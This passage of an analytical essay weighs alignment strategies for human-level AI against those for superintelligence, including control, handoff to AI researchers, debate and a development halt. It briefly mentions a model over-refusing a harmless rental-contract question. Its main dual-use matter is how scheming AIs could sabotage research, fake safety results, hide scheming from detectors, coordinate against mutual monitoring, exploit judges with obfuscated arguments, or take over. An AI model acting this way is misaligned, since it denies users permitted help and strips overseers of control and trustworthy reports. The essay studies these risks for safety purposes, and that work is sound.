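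The last of these matters most for choosing between the two aims. MIRI expects AI to spend little time near human level, and points out that Go programs went within a year from never beating a professional to never losing to one. A critic in the comments on *The Problem* thought a three-year period of near-human AI would make a takeover about three times less likely. This is one person's judgement, but a period that long would give work on human-level systems a much better chance of affecting the outcome.

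### Research without a test

The main reason to start on superintelligence now is that if the first attempt has to succeed, most of the understanding has to come beforehand. But the difficulty of testing also makes the work slow and its results uncertain. MIRI doubts that a well-funded crash programme would find a solution. Whoever ran it would need enough expertise to pick out the few people with sound ideas from the many with strong incentives to oversell theirs, and would have to be willing to reject every proposal if none was good enough. MIRI thinks too few such experts exist, and concludes that the world should stop building towards superintelligence until it knows how to align one. It agrees with Wentworth about where the danger lies, but doesn't think more money for alignment research would be enough to deal with it.

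MIRI's doubts about organisations resemble an objection that one commenter made to Wentworth. The commenter argued that three of the seven variants in Wentworth's list are failures of leadership or management, which no technical research could prevent. In the other four, the commenter said, researchers fool themselves or misread their evidence, and a field with too many such people would fail whatever it worked on. If the commenter is right, the list is not an argument against control research in particular.

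Wentworth answered that technical knowledge changes what organisations can do. In a well-understood field such as electrical engineering, company leaders can use the knowledge, regulators can base rules on it, and middling researchers can work without deceiving themselves. The commenter was not persuaded and replied that a company that never asks its alignment team for help has a leadership problem, however good the science is.

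The answer works better for some variants than for others. A team that knew why each part of its solution was necessary could tell management which parts not to drop, and would be harder to flatter. A company that wanted only the appearance of safety could ignore this knowledge, although outsiders could more easily show that its safety case was bad. Researchers also have to gain the knowledge in time. MIRI thinks the work could easily take several generations of researchers, and Wentworth gives no reason in his reply to expect it sooner.

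A shortage of resources is another problem that better theory does not solve. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith separates the difficulty of evaluating AI research from the danger of scheming, much as Wentworth does. He adds that a developer with trustworthy AI researchers might still give them too little time, computing power, money or staff. He considers such practical failures extremely serious and has no clever answer to them.

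### Shlegeris's reply

Buck Shlegeris, one of the main proponents of AI control, called Wentworth's essay a reasonable account of control's limitations. He did not think it showed that control should get less than, say, 20% of safety research. His main reason was that stopping early AIs from escaping, or from sabotaging research on a large scale, seems to reduce risk whatever else turns out to be true. He thought the burden of proof lay with people who would ignore the problem. He had not published a detailed estimate of the problem's importance, partly because that would require a detailed forecast of how powerful AI will develop.

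The two positions are closer than they seem. A field can deserve a fifth of the effort even if most of the danger lies elsewhere, and Shlegeris does not present control as a complete plan. He also supports work on getting useful research out of AIs that aren't scheming, though he doesn't count it as control.

Shlegeris and Wentworth disagree more sharply about how scheming would affect the later stage. Shlegeris said that slop is probably much harder to deal with if the AIs producing it are also scheming. An AI that sabotaged alignment research would not cause a catastrophe directly, but it would make one more likely when superintelligence arrived. In the two-stage calculation, preventing this sabotage lowers r2 as well as r1. Wentworth includes such indirect harm in the part of the risk he considers small, so his conclusion depends on scheming being rare or easy to stop.

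Shlegeris thought this required Wentworth to believe that huge numbers of scheming AIs, each as able as the mathematician John von Neumann, wouldn't matter. Wentworth said he was relying on a range of other possibilities: the AIs that matter might arrive before there are that many of them, simple checks might keep working, scheming might not arise by default, or the AIs might fail to cooperate. He also argued that if slop and scheming both stayed at the levels seen in early 2025 models, slop would be by far the bigger obstacle to aligning superintelligence. That assumption is doubtful, because an AI better at research would probably be better at scheming too.

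About eight months later, Wentworth returned to the exchange because he thought some readers had wrongly concluded that he owed Shlegeris an answer. In his view, Shlegeris had accepted the limitations and restated an intuition that scheming is important. Wentworth expects scheming in early AI to be unlikely or comparatively easy to fix, and Shlegeris expects the opposite. Wentworth wrote that they had identified this disagreement but had not yet seriously debated it.

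## The case for putting human-level AI first

Most people who put human-level AI first agree with Wentworth that superintelligence is the greater danger, but disagree with him about who should deal with it. In their view, humans by themselves need only make the first human-level AIs safe and able enough to take over safety research, and those AIs can then work out how to make superintelligence safe.

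In 2022, Jan Leike, then on OpenAI's alignment team, proposed starting with human-level AI. He called the target a minimum viable product for alignment, after the business term for the simplest version of a product that is good enough to use. The AI would not have to be smarter than the best human experts, because it could work faster and try many more ideas in parallel. It would not have to be perfectly aligned either, because it could do useful research without access to the open internet, and even if it didn't tell people everything it knew, so long as some of what it told them helped.

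Leike's optimism rests largely on the claim that judging an idea is easier than having one. He said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that this holds for many tasks, including alignment research. An AI could then propose a million ideas and people could pick out the best, but this would work only if the reviewers rarely approved bad ideas. Suppose that one idea in 10,000 is good, and that reviewers approve every good idea and 1% of the bad ones. From a million ideas, they would approve 100 good ones and about 10,000 bad ones. More ideas would not improve that ratio, though better reviewing would.

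Leike pointed out that if people can't recognise a good alignment proposal even with AI help, they won't adopt good proposals from humans either. But as Bowkis and colleagues argue, an AI's mistakes may be harder to spot than a person's.

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team, led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher. In *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), an interview on Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP, Leike said he expected progress in machine learning to automate designing and running experiments anyway. His team's job was to automate the harder judgements, such as what to study next after finishing a paper. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after both leaders had left, so the team never fully tested the plan.

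### Why start with the researcher

Carlsmith used to judge the difficulty of alignment by asking how hard it would be for humans alone to build an aligned superintelligence. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* he calls that the wrong question. He argues that if humans could do it alone, they could also build an aligned AI researcher, which is no harder, and then get its help with the rest. And even if they couldn't do it alone, they might still be able to build the researcher and succeed with its help.

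This is a good argument about what is possible, but it would matter little in practice if aligning the AI researcher were almost as hard as aligning the superintelligence. Carlsmith thinks it is much easier, but grants that people can dispute this. He also sees a reason to hurry, because once AIs do most of the work of improving AI capabilities, safety research that depends on slow and scarce humans will probably fall behind. He doubts that developers will hold back long enough for it to catch up.

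Carlsmith is most optimistic about automating research that people can check by experiment or formal proof. Much alignment research resembles ordinary science, where people have a good record of telling sound results from unsound ones. Other parts resemble philosophy, where people mostly have to think a question through and often fail to agree. Automated experimenters could do a lot of work on how to supervise AIs in those harder areas before anyone had to rely on an AI's philosophical judgement. People could keep reviewing the research and intervene only when they found a problem. Carlsmith therefore thinks that having AI researchers as good as top experts does not require a handoff.

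### Passing the buck

In 2025 the safety researcher Joshua Clymer described how a developer might make the final transfer, which he called passing the buck. Bowkis and colleagues based the series of agents they analyse partly on his plan. Clymer expects human influence to fade gradually. Suppose AI agents complete 10,000 four-hour research tasks a day, as much as 5,000 people could do in an eight-hour day. Somebody could still click "approve" before each deployment, but nobody would know if the agents were fabricating safety results. The company would in effect have already passed the buck, whatever its official procedures.

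Clymer describes three strategies:

- **One-time handoff:** an AI takes on the whole job of creating a safe superintelligence.
- **Iterated handoff:** an AI builds a more capable successor and passes the job on to it.
- **Deference to an adviser:** the developer asks an AI whether to trust that same AI with either of these jobs.

Clymer compares the strategies to the options of a chief executive who hires a project manager, hires a recruiter to find one, or asks a credible friend who thinks he would suit the post. The adviser strategy works only if the adviser is honest, since a scheming AI would recommend itself. Clymer adds that even an honest adviser might overlook something important, and that developers will struggle to notice unless they understand what the later work involves. Ideally, he would combine the strategies.

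Clymer asks whether handing oversight to AIs would be safer than keeping humans in charge of it, not whether it would be safe in absolute terms, since humans also make mistakes, leak secrets and sometimes sabotage their employers. He concludes that it would be safer if the AIs are more trustworthy than the people they replace and more capable in every respect that matters to the job. A developer could test capability by removing the safety research of 2024 from an AI's training data and seeing whether the AI rediscovers the results. Trustworthiness is harder to establish because an AI might behave well only during tests.

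By this standard, a handoff could be the right choice even if it would probably end in disaster, as long as human oversight were more likely to fail. The comparison helps a developer choose between the two, but it doesn't provide an estimate of r2.

As a second line of defence, Clymer proposes having AIs monitor one another, so that any AI that wanted to rebel would first have to find allies without being reported. Dictators whom almost everyone hates sometimes stay in power for years because their opponents face the same difficulty. But copies of one AI might predict one another's behaviour well enough to coordinate, and Clymer considers the method brittle.

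Leike would not spend most human effort on superintelligence directly, because AIs may be able to do that work faster. If they had only six months to make superintelligence safe but worked ten times as fast as people, they could do the equivalent of five years' work. They would also have the advantage of working with the systems they were trying to align. He would keep some people on superintelligence in case progress is too fast for this plan. An alignment researcher who commented on his proposal thought that getting good research out of early AIs is about as important as doing the research ourselves. The researcher thought the best argument for doing it ourselves may be that working hard on a task is a good way to learn how to automate it.

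### Handing off just above the minimum

The most detailed plan comes from Redwood Research, a nonprofit known for its work on AI control. *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, by Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny, is written for a rushed developer with perhaps a few months to spare. Greenblatt and Stastny would much rather have longer and think a hurried handoff carries huge risks, but they recommend it because the alternatives may be worse. They mostly assume the developer has separately ensured that its AIs are not scheming.

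Proponents of putting human-level AI first would hand safety research and strategy to AIs only slightly above the minimum ability needed for that work, and probably no more capable than top human experts. More capable AIs are more likely to scheme, harder to supervise, harder to contain while people prepare the handoff, and more damaging if stolen. The extra ability would bring little benefit, since AIs at the level of top experts might already run more than 30 times as fast as people. If these AIs needed a more capable successor, they could study the question at that speed and decide for themselves when to build one.

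Greenblatt and Stastny also worry that companies will keep making their AIs more capable while putting off the handoff, because handing over control sounds more frightening than training a better model. They think the training may be more dangerous.

The minimum capability needed for safety research might be very high. Human experts learn new subjects from little data, and safety research may require the same ability. An AI that learned as efficiently as a person, but from far more data than anyone could read in a lifetime, would soon be superhuman in most fields. In that case, no safe, merely human-level researcher would ever be available. Greenblatt and Stastny guess that AIs can manage without this ability by using more data and their other advantages, but they aren't confident. They say this doubt makes their proposal look substantially less attractive.

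### The basin of good deference

The first AIs to take over safety work from humans would not have to be perfect if they could build better successors. The Redwood Research plan calls this hope the "basin of good deference". An AI is in the basin if it is aligned, wise and competent enough to make its successors better in all three respects without causing a catastrophe along the way. Clymer similarly describes a ball in a bowl, which rolls back to the bottom after a small push but falls out after a large one.

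Such repairs could matter a great deal over many generations. Suppose an AI starts with a flaw that spoils 10% of its important decisions, and each generation makes the flaw a fifth smaller in its successor. After ten generations, the flaw spoils about 1% of those decisions, but if each generation makes it a fifth larger instead, it spoils about 62%. A small difference in how well the AIs correct mistakes can therefore decide the outcome. They can correct only the mistakes they notice, so a flaw may grow undetected if all the copies share a blind spot.

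To be in the basin, an AI would need both good intentions and good judgement about when to make AI more capable and when to stop and work on safety. If strategy were the AIs' only weakness, people could make some of these decisions at first. Greenblatt and Stastny feel fairly confident that something like the basin exists, although they admit that nobody knows how it works. They think it is more likely that the basin is very hard to reach than that it doesn't exist. Without a basin, people could still use AIs for other tasks, but they would need another long-term plan, such as a pause of several decades.

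Staying in the basin takes effort, which Greenblatt and Stastny call a tax and measure as a proportion of the effort put into making the AIs more capable. The tax might be close to zero if somebody finds a method that keeps working as AIs improve, or it might be 1,000%. Suppose two developers could each reach a decisive level of capability in two months by working on nothing else. With a tax of 50%, the careful one takes three months, so it needs a one-month lead. With a tax of 1,000%, it needs a 20-month lead. The AIs might be able to gain more time, for instance by negotiating with rivals or sharing better safety methods with them.

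Greenblatt and Stastny estimate that AIs with a good start have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks with a small or moderate lead, such as a month. They put a question mark after the figure and give no calculation for it. The estimate also assumes people have already done the difficult part, which is building AIs that aren't scheming and are good enough to begin.

Suppose the chance of that good start is g, and that a bad start always ends in catastrophe. If the estimate is 90%, the chance of surviving the second stage is 0.9g. For r2 to be 20%, g has to be about 89%, and each point added to g lowers r2 by 0.9 points. In the earlier example with r2 at 20%, stage-one work had to cut r2 by 4.4 points to match direct work on superintelligence, and raising g by five points would be enough to do that. So if the estimate is anywhere near right and people can actually raise g, there is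 a strong case for putting human-level AI first.

### Testing work that nobody can check

To get that good start, the Redwood Research plan aims for AIs that match top human safety experts in research ability and judgement. Besides programming well, the AIs would have to foresee dangers, answer philosophical questions and make strategic decisions without much feedback. Thousands or even hundreds of thousands of copies might work at 50 times human speed for months, with each copy doing the equivalent of a decade or two of human work. During that time their goals must not drift, and they must not talk one another into delusions.

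Human experts disagree about nearly everything important here, so it isn't obvious whose judgement the AIs should match. Greenblatt and Stastny think it would be enough to match any of several well-known researchers. Their list includes Nate Soares, who thinks a human-level AI could not solve the problem, so an AI with his views might advise its developer to stop. Poor choices might make the work five times slower, but Greenblatt and Stastny don't expect this to raise the risk much if the AIs have a moderate amount of time.

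They suggest several tests. A developer could keep the results of some field, such as string theory, out of an AI's training data and see whether the AI makes sensible progress in it, or ask the AI to reproduce unpublished research by MIRI. Traps that offer an easy but forbidden reward would catch some kinds of misbehaviour. Nearer the handoff, the developer could run a long trial project. If the AIs were going to work on their own for five months, a one-month trial at 50 times human speed would cover about four years of human work. Their good behaviour would then have to last only five times as long as the trial.

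The main difficulty is therefore judging the work, rather than its length. People might need many months or years to check several years' worth of conceptual research. Greenblatt and Stastny propose studying this indirectly, by training an AI under deliberately weak supervision and then having better judges assess its work. If judges much better than those who trained the AI rate its work highly, that is some evidence that an AI trained by the best judges will do well on work nobody can judge.

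Bowkis and colleagues explain why the last step remains uncertain. People can't directly measure how well training carries over to a task if they can't tell good work on that task from bad. Splitting a hard question into easier ones helps only if people can judge the parts and combine the answers correctly, and no existing method deals well with answers whose errors are related. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing methods on tasks that experts can judge and other people can't, which is close to the Redwood idea. A method that failed these tests would be a poor choice for a handoff, but success would be weaker evidence, because the gap between a layperson and an expert may not resemble the gap between an expert and a question that no human understands.

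Greenblatt and Stastny expect their tests to be useful for improving AIs, but not to provide a high level of assurance. They think the testing would be much easier with a few years available, and would probably go badly if it had to be done in a few months.

### How to spend the lead

A developer with a lead has to divide it between preparing the handoff and leaving the AIs enough time afterwards. Greenblatt and Stastny would compare the benefit of spending a little more time on preparation with the benefit of giving the AIs that time instead. If the AIs are very fast, most of the lead should go to preparation.

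A reader who diagrammed the argument estimated how much AIs could speed up safety research. He imagined a careful company with a lead of one to twelve months, and a rival three months from the point at which its AI starts to improve itself rapidly. If making AI safe would take human researchers 25 to 125 years, the work would have to go 100 to 500 times faster to finish in three months. AIs might think 50 times as fast as people. Expanding from 1,000 human researchers to 100,000 AIs might add a factor of 10 to 20, and working day and night a factor of three. Together, these factors would make the work 1,500 to 3,000 times faster, which is more than required and leaves some room for waste. But each factor is a guess, and slow experiments or a shortage of computing power could delay the whole project.

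Having humans check AI work would certainly slow it down. The reader thought that people with AI assistance might be able to supervise work going ten times as fast as their own, but not a hundred times. This limit is the main argument for handing the work over to AI rather than continuing to supervise it.

The same numbers cast doubt on the claim that more capable AIs would bring little benefit. Greenblatt and Stastny argue that if people need a few months to prepare the handoff, it hardly matters whether the AIs then work 20 or 500 times as fast as humans. That is true if the AIs have one year of human work to do, which would take 18 days at the lower speed. But 25 years of work would take 15 months at the lower speed and 18 days at the higher one. Either the first AIs must work much faster than 20 times human speed, counting all their copies, or they will have to build faster successors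 almost at once.

Waiting allows more testing, which lowers the chance of handing over to schemers, but waiting too long can make matters worse. If a company's present AIs no longer have time to finish, it has to train more capable ones, which uses up more of the lead and raises the risk of scheming. On the other hand, a disaster in six months rather than one would leave more time for something to help, such as a government stepping in or the rival running into trouble. The reader thought the case for an early handoff was broadly right, but warned that his diagram added no rigour to it and that different values for unknown quantities could change the conclusion.

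### AIs that could rebel

AIs should be able to do alignment research for some period before a takeover, although an AI able to solve the alignment problem may also be able to seize power. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* Carlsmith expects any AI that could take over to be capable of alignment research at the level of top human experts. Such an AI would probably have to solve the alignment problem for itself before building successors. Greenblatt and Stastny also think a takeover is unlikely to happen before AIs can do this research.

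This shows that people will probably have an opportunity, but it gives them no margin of safety. After a full handoff, nobody checks the AIs closely enough to stop them, so safety depends on the AIs not wanting to rebel. Greenblatt and Stastny think scheming would probably account for most of the remaining risk for a careful developer with a lead of months.

Yudkowsky raised a related objection in an online exchange with Clymer. He asked how people could train an AI to produce good arguments about alignment if they can't tell good ones from bad ones. His example was an imagined funder in 2020 that wrongly expected human-level AI around 2050, and whose judges gave every essay prize to somebody who reassured them. He asked how that funder could train an AI to tell it that its forecast was wrong.

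Clymer replied that the AI should learn how careful people improve their opinions, rather than the opinions they hold now. For example, AIs that faithfully simulated a researcher working for three months might together build a simulation of the same researcher working for six months, and so on up to decades. Because each step is small, each generation would mainly have to check that the next one was not faking good behaviour. Critics answered that many short efforts can't always replace one long one. Yudkowsky thought that an AI able to simulate him would already be dangerous. Clymer agreed that the scheme was probably inefficient and said he had meant it only as an illustration.

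The critics then focused on the faking, which one called almost the whole of the alignment problem, since training an AI not to show signs of scheming may just teach it to hide them. Another participant proposed using the detector only to reject models. When it found a schemer, the developer would start again with a different training method, so no model would be trained on the detector's results.

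How well this works depends on how common scheming is. Suppose the detector catches 90% of schemers and never flags an honest model. If half of all training runs produce schemers, about 9% of the models that pass will be schemers. If 99% of runs produce them, about 91% will be. An imperfect detector therefore helps a developer a lot if honest models are fairly common, but not if they are rare.

Yudkowsky is right that a safe handoff requires progress on two of the hardest parts of the superintelligence problem: detecting deception in a capable AI, and getting good work out of it where nobody can check. Under the handoff plan, people would tackle both with AIs near their own level, which they can study and, for a time, contain. That makes the task easier, though perhaps by less than the phrase "human-level" suggests.

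### Companies that don't follow the plan

The handoff plan also needs a developer that wants to carry it out. Researchers at Redwood Research expect this to be a problem. A company might deny that it was deferring to its AIs, because this sounds alarming, and so never prepare them for the decisions that matter most to safety. It might also dislike hearing from a wise and honest AI that, for example, the company had been reckless, and train the AI not to voice such opinions.

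A company could also ignore the AIs' advice to slow down. Greenblatt and Stastny imagine leaders who prefer a 90% chance of building superintelligence themselves, with a 30% risk of an AI takeover, to a 20% chance of building it with no risk. Such leaders might order the AIs to proceed as fast as possible. A month's lead would then do little good, because the AIs would not be free to use it for safety.

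## Two other answers: methods for every level, and stopping before superintelligence

The choice between human-level AI and superintelligence would matter less if one method could make both safe, or if nobody built superintelligence until people understood it far better. Some researchers are looking for such a method, while others want governments to forbid superintelligence for now.

### Methods that keep working

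The alignment researcher Paul Christiano made an early case in *Scalable AI control* for methods that work at any level of AI ability. (He used "AI control" to mean alignment in general.) He calls a method scalable if it keeps working, and preferably works better, as AI systems improve, without needing a stream of new ideas to keep up.

In one of his examples, an AI plans parties and learns from a user who presses a button to reward it. This works while the user is the better planner. Once the AI plans better than the user, it learns to produce plans that look good to the user rather than plans that lead to good parties. A very capable AI might get its reward by deceiving or threatening the user.

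Another example is a car that learns by copying human drivers, including their slow reactions, so it can never drive much better than they do. The method stays safe, but companies that want better driving will switch to something else. Christiano therefore wanted alignment methods that would cost little as well as keep working. Ideally, their share of the total cost would shrink towards zero as AIs became more powerful.

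Carlsmith sets an easier target than Christiano. By his definition, a civilisation can solve the alignment problem without being able to keep pace with extremely incautious developers. But a developer who reached Christiano's target would hardly need a lead over its rivals.

Researchers can start on scalable methods without knowing which level is more dangerous. They take a current training method and ask what would happen if the AI became extremely good at earning its reward. Christiano would begin with foreseeable progress, such as faster computers and better training algorithms. He would accept a method that made future systems 1% harder to deploy, but not one that relied on insights nobody has had yet. He guessed that AI would turn out fine without any special effort, and saw his work partly as a hedge in case he was wrong.

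A scalable method would reduce the risk at both stages. If r1 is 10% and r2 is 20%, halving r1 alone raises the chance of survival by 4 percentage points, halving r2 alone raises it by 9, and halving both raises it by 13.5. So a project that would halve both risks if it succeeded is worth more than a guaranteed halving of r1 if its chance of success is above about 30%, and worth more than a guaranteed halving of r2 if that chance is above about 67%.

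### How debate is meant to work

Debate is one of the best-known candidates for a scalable method. Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in 2018. Two equally capable AIs defend opposite answers to a question and attack each other's arguments. A human or a weaker AI decides which one won, and training rewards the winner. Each debater has a reason to point out the other's mistakes, so the judge does not have to find them.

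Suppose the question is whether White can force a win in a board game with 40 moves left and ten options at each move. There are 10⁴⁰ ways to continue, far too many for anyone to check. But if one AI claims that White can force a win and another denies it, they can play the game out, and the judge only has to follow 40 moves to see who wins. If White can force a win and both AIs play perfectly, the AI that said so will win. In a debate about a research result, the AIs exchange objections and replies instead of moves.

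*The Oversight Game* (2025) summarises the general result that debate with optimal play lets a polynomial-time judge answer any question in PSPACE. Such a judge's working time grows only moderately with the size of the question. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if it needs an astronomical number of steps. In theory, a judge could therefore oversee reasoning far too long to check directly.

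In an interview Tom Reed recorded in June 2026, Irving used the example of Lyndon Johnson to explain why the opponent matters. As Senate majority leader, Johnson could choose when to call a vote, so he waited until enough of his opponents had left the chamber. An equally skilled rival could have told the other senators what Johnson was doing, and they could then have changed the rule without being as clever as either man.

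Real debaters do not play perfectly. At OpenAI, Beth Barnes ran experiments in which people argued about physics problems before a judge who did not know the answers. She found several winning tricks and changed the rules to stop them, but there was one she could not stop. A dishonest debater could give a long, complicated argument containing a mistake that neither side could find, though the honest debater might suspect it was there. If such an argument has 200 steps and one is false, a judge who checks five at random has a 2.5% chance of finding it.

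Researchers call this the problem of obfuscated arguments. Irving told 80,000 Hours that it could affect any method in which AIs help people supervise stronger AIs, and that nobody has a good solution. The problem could also make a superintelligence's false claims hard to refute, because even a superintelligent opponent has limits and might not find the flaw.

AIs may learn to exploit a judge's biases, which *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) calls "judge hacking". *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) also summarises earlier experiments in which oversight by debate succeeded less often as the supervised AI grew stronger. Debate may therefore be useful at several levels without being scalable in Christiano's sense.

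### The step past human level

Irving later became chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute and has since co-founded Resolution, a nonprofit that works on aligning superintelligence. He thinks the leading AI companies all have roughly the same plan, which is to train their models to have a good character, use AIs to help supervise training, and monitor the results closely. In his view this could work, but nobody has a strong argument that it will keep working once AIs are better than the people supervising them.

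He expects a "phase shift" at that point, because all existing evidence comes from models that people can still mostly supervise. At DeepMind he worked on Sparrow, a chatbot that had learned to avoid racist statements when answering factual questions. When the team trained it to write poetry as well, it still avoided racism in its answers but readily wrote racist poems.

Reed suggested that more capable models would generalise better. Irving replied that a recent Claude model had mistaken a question about his rental contract for something like a cyberattack. This mistake is weak evidence of danger, since refusing a harmless request is very different from seizing power, but it shows that capable models still misapply what they learn in training.

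His better example is Go, where a program that trains only against a weak opponent of fixed strength learns moves that beat that opponent but loses badly to a strong one. An AI that trains to satisfy human judges may similarly learn how to fool them. Go programs avoid this by playing against copies of themselves, which improve as they do, and debate uses the same idea. But a debate is decided by a judge, who may not improve at all, rather than by fixed rules as in Go.

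Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) describe Google DeepMind's approach, which has a nearer target, in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a common name for AI at about human level. They plan for AI that at least matches the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. They do not expect progress to stop there, but they assume it will be roughly continuous, meaning that steady growth in computing power and research effort will not produce a sudden large jump in general ability. If so, developers can prepare for the abilities that might appear next, test their methods as they go, and leave the problems of much more powerful systems for later.

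This is a reasonable way to divide the work if each generation of AI gives developers enough warning about the next. But Irving's phase shift could happen even if progress is continuous, as Shah and colleagues assume. An AI's abilities could grow smoothly while its supervisors went from understanding most of its work to understanding very little of it within a generation or two. Developers would have time to respond only if those generations arrived slowly, or if their tests showed that supervisors were understanding less of the AI's work.

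### Whether scalable methods can arrive in time

Irving wants to study the safety problem of superintelligence before any company builds one. Researchers can't use today's models to see how a long debate between superintelligences would go, because the models' arguments become incoherent after a few exchanges. Resolution therefore plans to run small experiments that each recreate one expected obstacle, and to develop mathematical models of much stronger AIs.

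One of its aims is an asymptotic guarantee, a proof that a training method reduces the chance of unsafe behaviour to a tolerable level if it has enough time and data. According to Resolution, such proofs exist for some simple learning algorithms but not for neural networks, the technology behind current AI. Resolution doesn't expect to prove one for neural networks, but it hopes to prove guarantees under simplifying assumptions and then bring real training closer to those assumptions. Even a valid proof might not help much in practice, because it could show that honesty is a stable outcome of debate without showing that ordinary training reaches that outcome.

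Time is also short. Irving's most likely date for superintelligence is two to three years away, although he thinks it could take ten or twenty. Resolution hopes to have 40–80 staff within two years, and has a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, $52 million of which depends on hiring and computing needs. It plans to speed up the work with AI, and thinks mathematics is a good place to start because computers can check proofs. But someone still has to choose which theorems are worth proving. Resolution is also not confident that automated research will succeed in time, even if the AIs doing it are not scheming.

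A method that works could also be too slow to use. Irving thinks the safe algorithms may be two to ten times slower than the unsafe ones. A project that would otherwise take six months would take between one and five years. Few companies would accept that while a rival was close behind, so a method too slow to meet Christiano's standard might be useful only if governments slowed everyone down.

### Closing the gates

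Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) argues against building these systems until people have the scientific understanding and institutions to do so safely. Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, defines AGI as AI that combines high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence, all at or above the level of top humans. He wants governments to "close the gates" to such systems. Companies could still build what he calls Tool AI, which would lack the full combination and stay under human control, but might be extremely capable at tasks such as designing drugs.

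He proposes four kinds of rules:

- **Accounting:** developers would have to measure and report the computing power they use to train and run large models.
- **Caps:** the law, backed by security features in AI chips, would limit that computing power.
- **Liability:** developers of the most dangerous systems would pay for any harm those systems caused, even if nobody had been careless.
- **Tiered regulation:** the more capable and autonomous a system was, the stronger the safety guarantees its developer would have to provide.

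Aguirre thinks governments could enforce the caps because only a handful of companies make specialised AI chips.

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, sets a higher limit. Its signatories, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, call for a ban on developing superintelligence that would last until there is broad scientific consensus that people can build it safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so. The statement is only a few lines long and does not explain how to enforce the ban. Scientific consensus could also take a very long time to reach, given how much experts disagree.

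A ban on superintelligence alone would allow companies to build human-level AIs and use them for alignment research, as Leike and Redwood Research propose. Aguirre's rules would also forbid most of these AIs, because a research workforce that can run by itself for months is autonomous, general and highly intelligent. People would have to work on alignment with narrower tools, which would be safer but probably much slower.

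### What a halt would change

A permanent halt would lower p, the chance that superintelligence ever follows human-level AI. A temporary halt would leave p almost unchanged, but could lower r2 if researchers used the time well. Either effect would make stage-one safety more valuable. Suppose r1 is 10% and r2 is 50%. Halving r1 then raises the chance of survival by 2.5 percentage points. If a halt gave researchers time to lower r2 to 20%, halving r1 would raise it by 4 points.

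Stopping between the two stages would also prolong the first one. If human-level AI carried a 1% risk of catastrophe each year, the total risk would be about 2% over two years but 18% over twenty. So people who want to stop just short of superintelligence have a strong reason to care about the safety of human-level AI, unless the annual risk falls quickly with experience. Aguirre's proposal to stop earlier would largely avoid this problem.

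Delay could also harm sick people, since a safe superintelligence might cure many diseases. Yudkowsky and Soares, in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, answer that they want to build it later rather than never. They add that medical research would continue in the meantime, with help from narrow AI, and that a rogue superintelligence would kill the sick along with everyone else.

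Waiting could be worthwhile even if the risk is lower than their very high estimate. About 60 million people die each year. If a safe superintelligence would have prevented every death from the day it arrived, a ten-year delay would allow about 600 million deaths, or 7.5% of the world's population. Even counting only people alive today, the delay would be worth it if it cut the risk of extinction by more than about 7.5 percentage points.

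### Making a halt last

In *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, a chapter of his essay, Aguirre lists four ways a race to AGI can end: an agreement or an outside force stops it, one side wins and stops the others, the rivals destroy each other's ability to continue, or several of them reach superintelligence at about the same time. He thinks only the first could turn out well. Even coming close to victory would be dangerous, because nuclear-armed rivals might attack rather than accept defeat.

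This is a good argument for wanting an agreement, but it doesn't make one likely because, as Aguirre says, each side expects the other to rush ahead if it stops. He hopes political will can come from more people understanding what the companies are doing.

In June 2026 Irving said that the right time to slow down was "now", or preferably some time ago. He thought fewer than ten people, including company heads and national leaders, could bring about a slowdown if they all agreed, but he was unsure whether the political will existed. Company heads did not want to hear that they should slow down alone. He wanted governments to build defences against dangerous uses of AI, arrange short pauses before the riskiest training runs, and attempt a broader treaty. A treaty would need inspections as well as technical monitoring, and would not affect every company equally.

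Some alignment researchers would prioritize a halt over their own research. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, one of the team's researchers says that most AI safety work is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence comes soon, and generally gives higher priority to delaying it.

A halt would also have to keep working as algorithms improve. If these improvements halved the computing power needed for a given ability every year, then after ten years a developer under the original cap could do what once took about a thousand times as much computing power. Regulators would have to keep lowering the cap or restrict research on algorithms, which is much harder to monitor than chips. If human-level AIs were allowed to do that research, the cap might become obsolete much sooner.

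The halt could also collapse for political reasons. If the chance of collapse were 5% each year, the halt would have a 36% chance of lasting twenty years. An early collapse might still leave the world better off if alignment research had advanced in the meantime, but it could leave the world worse off if careful developers had obeyed the rules while others prepared in secret, putting the least careful developer ahead when the race resumed.

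Irving does not expect a slowdown to stop progress altogether, but he still favours one. He thinks the economic cost would be bearable because people have barely begun to make full use of existing models.

### Spreading the bets

In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), Anthropic described three kinds of scenario. In the optimistic ones, existing techniques are already almost enough to align advanced AI, and the main dangers are misuse and social disruption. In the intermediate ones, catastrophe is plausible, and avoiding it takes a lot of scientific and engineering work. In the pessimistic ones, nobody can reliably align very powerful AI, so the best use of safety research is to prove this and persuade the world to stop developing it. Anthropic did not know which kind of scenario was real, so it wanted research that would be useful in all three.

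According to Irving, Anthropic's plan by 2026 relied on character training, AI-assisted supervision and monitoring, the same broad combination its main competitors used. That combination suits the optimistic scenarios and some of the intermediate ones. Resolution, which competes with the companies for researchers and so isn't a neutral critic, complains that their safety research has narrowed to too few approaches, nearly all of them experimental. Its own plan is deliberately broader. It began with six areas, from learning theory to philosophy, and hopes that a few will succeed.

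The case for funding both alignment research and work on a halt depends on diminishing returns. Uncertainty alone does not justify a split, because if every dollar spent on alignment research did more expected good than a dollar spent on securing a halt, a funder should spend everything on alignment research. Suppose that successive grants of $100 million to alignment research would raise the chance of survival by 3, 2 and 1 percentage points, while the same grants to work on a halt would raise it by 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5. A funder with $300 million would gain 6 points by giving everything to alignment research, and 7.5 by giving two grants to alignment research and one to work on a halt.

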